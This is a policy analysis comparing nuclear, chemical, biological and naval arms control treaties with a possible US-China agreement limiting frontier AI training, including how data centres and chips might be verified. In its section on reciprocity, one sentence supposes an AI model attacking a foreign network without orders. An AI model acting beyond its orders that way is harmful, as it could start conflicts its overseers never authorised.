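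The value of winning and the cost of racing matter as much as each side's odds of winning. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026) reports that many people in the industry expect the first company to master recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI, which then does the same) to gain a permanent lead. If winning were worth 200 in the model, estimates adding up to more than 110 percent would rule out a deal. But fear of the race makes a deal easier. If each side expected racing to cost 25 instead of 10, because the winner might lose control of what it built, 25 would be left over for a deal even in the middle row. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and that an American official thought this reflected private opinion in Xi's government.

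### Whether any lead would be enough

The strongest argument against widening the gap first is that Washington would never feel far enough ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that several people told her on a visit to Washington that tighter chip controls and less distillation would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She points out that benchmarks had shown China behind throughout the past year, while people kept saying that it was catching up or about to win.

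She thinks they look beyond benchmarks to other supposed Chinese strengths, such as talent and electricity, and often misjudge those too. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful computing. If she is right, no particular gap makes a deal more likely, because anxiety about losing keeps Americans from slowing down. More export controls would widen the American lead without reducing that anxiety.

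80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, gives a similar estimate of six and a half months and adds that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Unlike Sacks, it uses these figures to question the idea that America cannot afford to slow down.

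Qian and McGuire could both be right, because Qian writes about the United States slowing down by itself and McGuire about what China believes. If a wider lead reduced China's estimate of its chances from 45 to 30 percent but raised the American estimate from 80 to 95, the total would still be 125 percent and there would still be no deal. Qian's argument also has a gap, because nobody knows how Washington would behave with a three-year lead. Epoch AI has never measured a Chinese lag of more than 14 months.

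Trying to widen the lead could also damage the talks in the meantime. China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths used in missiles and drones, and it already accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again in November 2026, the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The two leaders nevertheless agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that American labs must keep their lead, but that this agreement has "nothing to do with competition". Both countries can keep training better models under a rule about how armies use AI, so the gap matters much less for such a rule than for a limit on training.

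## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties compared

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while preparing for war with each other, so their treaties are the obvious precedent for a deal between two AI rivals. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think it helped that only two governments had to agree, and that other countries found it easier to join a treaty once those two had taken the lead. But the two governments also spent years failing to agree, and the United States and Russia let the last treaty limiting their nuclear weapons expire in February 2026. Some treaties with far more members have lasted longer.

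### The nuclear treaties in order

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the first of these treaties, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allows them underground. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, talks on banning all tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961 the Americans and British proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which they could detect without inspectors. The Soviets refused, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a partial ban, and the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

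The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 after five years of failed negotiations among the same three governments, so the small number of parties cannot explain why they succeeded then. By 1963 they had given up on banning underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened American and Soviet leaders.

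France and China never signed. France kept testing above ground until 1974, and China until 1980. Radioactive fallout still dropped a great deal, because the two countries that tested most had stopped testing above ground. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since President Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. It remains in force, with more than 120 parties.

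The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Many countries helped negotiate it, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors into their civilian nuclear sites. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. The NPT is still in force and has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too.

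The superpowers negotiated the next treaties alone. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements by May 1972, according to the Arms Control Association. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200, later 100, interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have restricted such missiles, but Global Zero's *From SALT to START* notes that it never entered into force and expired in 1985. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against "rogue states" and terrorists.

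The Soviet Union breached SALT II by developing a forbidden missile and encrypting test data, and breached the ABM Treaty by building a prohibited radar (Egel and Vaynman, 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). Neither agreement collapsed as a result. While these violations were still unresolved, the two sides negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

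START I, which the superpowers signed in July 1991, limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. The Soviet Union broke up five months later and left its weapons in four countries. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty and gave up the weapons they had inherited. The treaty survived this increase from two parties to five and expired in December 2009.

Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that both countries announced they had met the treaty's limits by February 2018. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia stopped allowing inspections and sharing data in 2023, although both sides said they were still respecting the limits.

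President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but President Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump wanted a better deal that included China. China refuses to negotiate with Russia and the United States because it has about 600 warheads and they have around 4,000 each.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian state news agency TASS (2026) noted that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty for the first time since 1972. Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское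 «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

New START's end partly supports the view that agreements are easier when fewer states are involved. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", and the Kyiv Independent (*New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. A treaty that limited Russia but not China was less useful to Washington than it had been in 2010. But Russia had suspended inspections in 2023, amid its war in Ukraine, so the treaty was already failing because of a conflict between its two members.

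The two arsenals have shrunk from more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 8,000. It is hard to say how much of this reduction the treaties caused, because most of it came after the Cold War, when both countries had less use for the weapons.

### How the superpowers kept others out

In March 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than thirty countries have considered building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. The small number of nuclear powers is therefore partly a result of arms control, so it cannot simply explain why arms control worked.

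Political scientists had explained the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly give up nuclear weapons as long as others do, or as a cartel, in which strong countries stop weak ones from getting them. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it has to be both. Suppose the two superpowers gain 100 from a world with few nuclear powers and lose 10 for each country they force to give up its programme. If thirty countries want the bomb whatever anyone else does, the superpowers would lose 300 by stopping them all, which is more than they would gain. But if twenty-five of them would rather go without as long as their neighbours do, the superpowers only have to force the other five, and lose 50.

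Neither superpower could easily do this alone. If Washington punished a country for its nuclear programme and Moscow did not, Moscow might gain an ally. Coe and Vaynman therefore say the superpowers colluded, meaning that the two rivals worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think the superpowers came to want this because allies had become harder to manage after getting the bomb, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. They also find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers treated countries that refused to join the NPT or broke it, and conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

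The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this motive, arguing in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany and that Washington changed its policy because Soviet missiles could by then reach the United States. In the late 1950s the Americans had been sharing nuclear weapons with their NATO allies instead of working with Moscow to stop the weapons' spread. There were already two superpowers then, so Nuti's objection is also evidence that having only two is not enough for collusion.

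Competing interests also limited collusion. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many local rivalries, such as India's with Pakistan, each a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the superpowers could build a treaty for everyone by combining it with two-party diplomacy, in which they privately threatened or bribed particular states.

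The evidence is less encouraging when there are more than two great powers. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, but that suppliers find it harder to cooperate when several great powers compete. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how this cooperation has broken down. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and supported sanctions on North Korea. The United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, and since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has bought weapons from Iran and North Korea and resisted pressure on them. Since 2018, China has called for easing sanctions on North Korea.

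The United States and China could collude over AI only if both wanted fewer countries to have it, but they currently compete to supply other countries, the United States with chips and China with open-weight models. They would also have trouble offering other countries a grand bargain like the nuclear one, in which a country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power. That is possible because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, reactors can run on fuel far below bomb grade. There is no comparable version of a frontier model that would help a hospital but not an army.

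### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote it, and they submitted identical drafts in 1971. President Nixon had already renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969.

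The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

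The BWC failed badly, but not because it had too many parties. The worst known violator, the Soviet Union, was one of the two countries that drafted it. Even if only the superpowers had signed, the United States would have had just as much trouble telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, just over 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated as much of a class of weapon under international supervision.

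Almost every country is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but two countries held most of the declared weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. The two had also agreed in 1990, before the CWC existed, to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The CWC's success is therefore compatible with the view that agreement is easier when a few countries hold most of a weapon.

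The convention has not stopped all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine. In 2018 assassins in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Russia. But Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's violations did not lead many other countries to use chemical weapons.

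### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Main holders | Parties | Verification | Civilian use | Military value | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | 5 | No inspectors, but ships are easy to see | None | Very high | Lasted until 1936 |
| Test ban, 1963 | 4 | 3, later over 120 | Detection from a distance | Very little | Fairly low, since underground tests could replace the banned ones | In force; French and Chinese tests continued for years |
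| NPT, 1968 | 5 | About 190 | Inspectors at civilian sites | Large, but separable | Very high | In force; nine nuclear powers |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | 2 | 2 | Satellites | None | Very high | Launchers frozen, warheads not; ABM Treaty ended in 2002 |
| BWC, 1972 | A few, in secret | Nearly 190 | None | Large and hard to separate | Low or uncertain | In force; huge Soviet violation |
| INF, 1987 | 2 | 2 | Inspectors and satellites | None | High, but other missiles could replace them | Whole class destroyed; ended in 2019 |
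| START I and New START | 2 | 5 under START I, 2 under New START | Inspectors and satellites | None | Very high | Large cuts; last treaty expired in 2026 |
| CWC, 1993 | 8, two of them with over 90 percent | 193 | Inspectors | Large, partly separable | Fairly low | In force; declared stocks gone, some use |
| A cap on frontier AI training | 2 states, about ten firms | At least 2 | Buildings visible, their use not | Nearly all of it | Probably high, still uncertain | None yet |

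None of the two-party treaties in the table is still in force, but all four treaties that were open to most countries are. One reason is that a two-party treaty ends when either member leaves, whereas the NPT continued without North Korea. The earlier calculation that a deal among twenty parties would last less than two years assumed that one breach would end it, but the multilateral treaties here have survived serious breaches.

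The comparison is somewhat unfair to two-party treaties because governments choose the form to suit the problem. Egel and Vaynman recommend multilateral treaties when a threat could come from anywhere and most countries lose little by complying, and two-party treaties when it comes from one rival. Most members of the BWC had no biological weapons to give up, whereas the United States and Russia had to give up weapons they relied on under their two-party treaties.

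### Number and the other explanations

Deterrence is probably the strongest rival explanation for the superpowers' success. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so a few hundred extra missiles added little to its security, and it lost little by accepting a cap. Deterrence also made it easier to trust that the other side would comply, since both knew what would happen if the agreement broke down.

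This kind of reciprocity can work without a treaty and among more than two countries. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Several armies had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it on the battlefields of Europe.

Reciprocity can also fail between just two countries. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then began the Blitz. An AI model that attacked a foreign network without orders might similarly be mistaken for a deliberate breach.

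Another explanation for nuclear arms limits is that nuclear missiles are large and easy to count. The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers in 1972 because they could count them by satellite. The same two governments, with the same deterrent, never agreed during the Cold War to a ban on underground tests, which would have been harder to verify. Ease of verification explains that difference better than the number of parties.

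The third explanation is that missiles and warheads have almost no civilian use, so states could limit them without inspecting ordinary factories or giving up a profitable industry. The CWC shows that a treaty is possible even when the civilian industry is enormous, but it required inspections of commercial chemical plants.

Lamberth and Scharre put more weight on military value. They note that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet countries have largely given up chemical weapons and not nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. They conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. This explains which weapons governments are willing to ban, but not why SALT and START limited the superpowers' most valuable weapons. The superpowers accepted those limits because both sides kept more than enough weapons to deter an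 attack.

The nuclear treaties are a poor test of which explanation is right, because most of the favourable conditions were present together. The two main holders could deter each other, and they were limiting large weapons with no civilian use. A better test would be a valuable, easily counted weapon that more than two powers held before nuclear deterrence existed.

### Five navies

Battleships met those conditions. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their largest warships and limit the rest. For every 10 tons of battleships that the United States or Britain could have, Japan could have 6, and France and Italy 3.5 each. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the treaty also limited fortified bases in the Pacific to make attacks across the ocean harder. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10 to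 7, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' messages and knew that it would settle for less.

Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. No inspectors checked compliance, and Maurer notes that both Japan and Germany, which was under separate naval limits, cheated on their commitments between the wars. Even so, five rivals stopped building battleships for more than a decade, without nuclear deterrence and when many admirals considered battleships the decisive weapon at sea.

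A smaller conference did worse in 1927, when the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers, which were warships smaller than battleships. France and Italy refused to attend. The talks failed mainly because the Americans and British, though on good terms, could not agree on how many cruisers each needed. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

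The naval treaties therefore suggest that five parties are not too many if they can count what they are limiting and agree on a ratio. They do not show that the number of parties is irrelevant, because these five countries owned nearly all the world's modern battleships and no outsider could easily ruin the deal. All five also wanted to save money after the First World War, which may have mattered as much as the treaty's design.

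### Where AI falls

A cap on frontier AI training would resemble SALT because two countries, the United States and China, have most of the capability it would limit. Many more actors have older and smaller models, so the number of parties that matter depends on what the treaty covers. The same is true of chemicals, since few countries have ever had large stocks of nerve gas but chlorine is widely sold.

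Limits on AI look easier to verify than limits on biological weapons but harder than limits on battleships. Large data centres are visible and take time to build. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted and a forbidden system differ only in software, a country can change the software as soon as inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. They suggest limiting visible physical features, such as the size of a drone or the chips in a data centre. The superpowers did the same when they restricted whole classes of missile, because they could not easily check which missiles carried nuclear warheads.

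Civilian use is a bigger obstacle to a treaty on AI than to one on anything else in the table. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to nineteenth-century governments agreeing to "no industrialization". Those governments tried to regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded.

Nobody yet knows AI's military value. Many armed forces expect it to transform war, and Lamberth and Scharre think this belief could prevent agreement even if it is exaggerated. According to Klyman and Piliero, the advantages of AI also do not level off as those of nuclear weapons do, which weakens the parallel with SALT. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred warheads but might gain a lot from a better AI model, so it would give up more by accepting a cap on AI.

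A cap on AI training would resemble SALT in covering only a few holders, but AI's extensive civilian use and the potential for hidden training make it more like the BWC. This is worrying because the BWC had the largest secret violation of any treaty in the table. The main reason to expect better compliance with an AI cap is that frontier training needs large numbers of chips, and a frontier data centre is much harder to hide than a fermentation tank. This advantage will shrink if training needs fewer chips every year.

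Narrower agreements look more promising. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, for instance, would affect no civilian business, and armies that did not want to hand over that decision would give up little. Countries have also found it easier to ban weapons before their armed forces depend on them, as they did with nuclear weapons on the seabed and in orbit. But a technology can develop in ways that an early ban does not cover. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A cap on training compute could have the same weakness if developers found another way to make models more capable.

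### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Part of the case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that both depend on a few physical inputs that are hard to get: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a frontier model. Klyman and Piliero accept this, though they are mostly critical of the analogy. They also think the United States and China have enough of the world's computing power to decide what controls to put on advanced AI, even though neither has a monopoly.

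McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the history of the superpower rivalry more useful than the technical comparison. He thinks an AI arms race could push countries into unsafe practices, and that governments can learn from how the superpowers managed theirs. Among other ideas, he recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one side makes a limited concession and invites the other to match it. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised to stop atmospheric tests as long as others did. The two sides completed the test ban the following month.

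McNamara also hopes a global agreement could stigmatise dangerous AI practices, as the NPT helped stigmatise nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre are less optimistic about norms. They think countries usually hold back because they fear retaliation, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons is a rare exception that may be weakening.

The most important objection is that governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own frontier models. McNamara notes that nuclear scientists mostly worked for the state, while the AI experts who advise governments are closer to commercial interests. An American president could order a missile dismantled without asking its manufacturer. Klyman and Piliero would borrow from the Outer Space Treaty instead, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to control their firms without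 owning the models.

The other main objection to the nuclear analogy is that a model is a file rather than a physical object. Klyman and Piliero contrast the ease of copying a published model with the difficulty of secretly moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders. The analogy therefore fits chips and large data centres better than finished models. For the same reason, Horowitz and Kahn, who reject an NPT for AI, could be right about the spread of older models but wrong about some limits on frontier training.

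Governments regulated nuclear weapons after seeing what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even then, the superpowers took eighteen years to agree on the test ban, and did so only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. AI has not caused deaths on anything like that scale, so Washington and Beijing would have to accept limits based on predictions that many of their own officials doubt.

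## How verification changes with the number of parties

Two governments can verify an agreement by inspecting each other. This becomes impractical with many parties, so large treaties usually rely on an international inspectorate. Proposals for AI use elements of both methods, but a data centre is harder to check than a missile base or a chemical plant.

### How two governments check each other

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia relied on several sources of information. Twice a year, each side told the other how many warheads it had deployed in total, on each type of missile and at each base. In between, each side sent a notification whenever it moved a weapon or changed a weapon's status. According to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of May 2012, the two sides exchanged more than 2,300 notifications in the treaty's first 15 months, about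 five a day.

Each side compared these figures with data from its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, which the treaty forbade the other side to obstruct. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are but not how many warheads a missile carries, so each side could also make 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites with only undeployed ones.

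On a Type One visit, the host first had to declare the number of warheads on every missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association explains that the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Even a small sample can deter cheating. If a base had 50 missiles and the host had lied about five of them, one visit would have a 10 percent chance of exposing the lie, and ten visits to such bases would have a 65 percent chance. If the host had lied about only one missile, ten visits would have an 18 percent chance of exposing it, but a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

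After Russia suspended inspections and data exchange under New START, the United States could still use satellites and spies to rule out a large violation, but not a small one. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the warhead limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times.

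Russia also refused to attend the commission where the two sides were supposed to settle disputes, and the United States responded by withholding its data. Since there were only two parties, nobody else could keep the system running.

### How an inspectorate checks many governments

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is. Inspectors visit regularly to measure the material, compare the buildings with their plans and maintain surveillance. They also look for undeclared sites, partly with tips from national intelligence agencies.

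Under an additional agreement that many governments have accepted, the IAEA can demand access to a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. It uses this power, called complementary access, sparingly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 183 such visits among that year's 3,011 verifications.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards to 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts its regular operating budget at €436.1 million, which pays for work on nuclear power, safety and development as well as verification.

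The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is smaller, with a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). It plans 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation objected to the lower figure because 241 a year had been normal before the pandemic.

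OPCW members declare their relevant chemical plants, and inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. At sensitive sites the rules allow "managed access". The host can cover equipment, log off computers and put papers away, but it must try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so an accuser does not need majority support. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no government has ever used this right. One reason may be that an accuser could expose its intelligence sources or be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

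Central inspectorates have had the most trouble with what governments do not declare. After Syria's former government fell, the OPCW (2026) obtained new information supporting its conclusion that the government had concealed the extent of its chemical weapons programme. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used complementary access to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, where it found man-made uranium particles. But inspectors still depend on the host to let them in. By November 2025, the IAEA (2025) had resumed inspections at many Iranian sites but had not regained full access to those hit by military attacks in June.

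Baker compared the track records of the two methods and found no known major failures in the strongest version of each, meaning the IAEA with its additional powers and the inspections under the INF Treaty, START and New START. An earlier version of the IAEA's system had repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker's comparison suggests that either method can work, although it could not include violations that nobody discovered.

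An inspectorate with many members also has trouble collecting their contributions. According to the EU, IAEA members had not paid €124.2 million in regular contributions, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. At the OPCW, 32 members were in arrears. This is the free-riding that Olson expected in large groups, and two governments avoid it when each pays for its own inspectors.

### Counting parties and counting sites

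If each of n parties inspects every other party, they need n(n − 1) inspection relationships, because each party inspects n − 1 others. A central inspectorate needs only n, one for each party.

| Parties | Relations if each inspects all the others | Relations with a central inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 193 | 37,056 | 193 |

If all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected each other as often as New START allowed, they would make about 667,000 inspections a year, more than 200 times as many as the IAEA makes. A shared inspectorate saves no work when there are only two parties, so the reason to have one would be that both sides might trust it more than they trust each other.

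The problem is smaller for AI than in the last row, because most countries have no frontier data centres to inspect. If 193 governments signed an AI agreement and only two of them hosted such centres, mutual inspection would need 384 relations and a central body would need two.

The amount of work also depends on how many sites there are. Suppose n parties have S sites between them, and each inspector must visit each site v times a year. A central body makes Sv visits a year. If each party instead inspects all the others' sites, the parties make S(n − 1)v visits in total. The table compares two large AI powers with ten small ones, assuming each inspector visits each site four times a year.

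| | Total sites | Visits by a central body | Visits if each inspects all the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 parties with 500 sites each | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 parties with 20 sites each | 200 | 800 | 7,200 |

With a central inspection body, inspecting the two large powers takes five times as much work as inspecting the ten small ones. The ten take more work only if each party insists on inspecting everything itself.

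The number of nuclear inspections allowed fell as the number of sites fell. START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, while New START, with the same two main parties, allowed only 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives two reasons: Russia had far fewer nuclear sites by then, and one inspection under the new treaty could cover what had previously taken two.

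For AI, the number of sites to inspect depends on the smallest site the agreement covers. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, all in data centres of 100,000, inspectors would have 200 sites to cover. If the chips were in groups of 5,000, they would have 4,000 sites, about three times as many as the IAEA visits. Inspectors could not safely ignore these smaller groups, because a developer might be able to link several of them for one training run.

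Sampling would also work less well for AI than for warheads. An agreement to stop frontier training might fail if one site broke it, and 18 visits a year to 1,000 data centres would reach fewer than 2 percent of them. Inspectors would probably have to install equipment to monitor each site continuously.

### Finding the chips and accounting for their time

Most plans for verifying AI agreements begin with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this at once if they agreed to it. Chips could also report their own locations remotely, but today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from faking the reports.

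Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They say tracking is easier when fewer countries have large amounts of computing power, because fewer governments have to cooperate. This clear advantage of small numbers depends on how few countries have the chips, not on how few sign the treaty.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre uses records of its work to show that too little chip time is left for a forbidden training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 percent of them to rule out such a run.

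A lower limit requires much better records. Inspectors would have to account for 99.2 percent of the time under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.92 percent under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If someone could spread a run of 10²⁶ FLOP across all 20 million chips in the earlier example, the world's records would have to be 99.96 percent complete.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors might let groups of 128 chips exchange data freely within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently contribute to a larger training run. Inspectors could check the restriction without seeing any code, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would still need physical access to every data centre large enough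 to matter.

### Checking what a data centre runs

Some agreements would do more than limit the size of training runs. For example, a government might promise that its firms will test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The other side would then need to know which model each firm tested and whether it released the same one, ideally without getting a copy of the model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how one side could check a developer's code and data without seeing them. Hardware in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the code and data in use. The string does not reveal the data, but it lets anyone who later receives the data confirm that nobody has changed it. The developer then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties have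 built and guard jointly. Computers there check the data against the commitment and run the other side's tests, which can also be secret, and only the result leaves the building.

This would be an automated version of the neutral inspector described earlier. Each government would have to satisfy itself that the equipment contains no hidden way of copying secrets, so approval would be slower with ten parties than with two, but more experts would have a chance to find a flaw.

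Harack and colleagues think either of two technologies could produce the commitments. The first is "confidential computing", which some leading AI chips already support and which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while a program uses it. The second is a new device placed in the network that connects the chips. Governments might be able to build such devices after only months of concentrated work, while putting new security features into the chips would take several years. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of installing the network devices at scale.

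They judge that agreements to pool resources for a common goal can be verified today, and that rules on what data centres compute would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about verifying agreements on AI in weapons, because weapons are often mobile and contain many military secrets.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about readiness in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could begin these three soonest,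 but nobody knows how well they would work. Cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until research has progressed much further.

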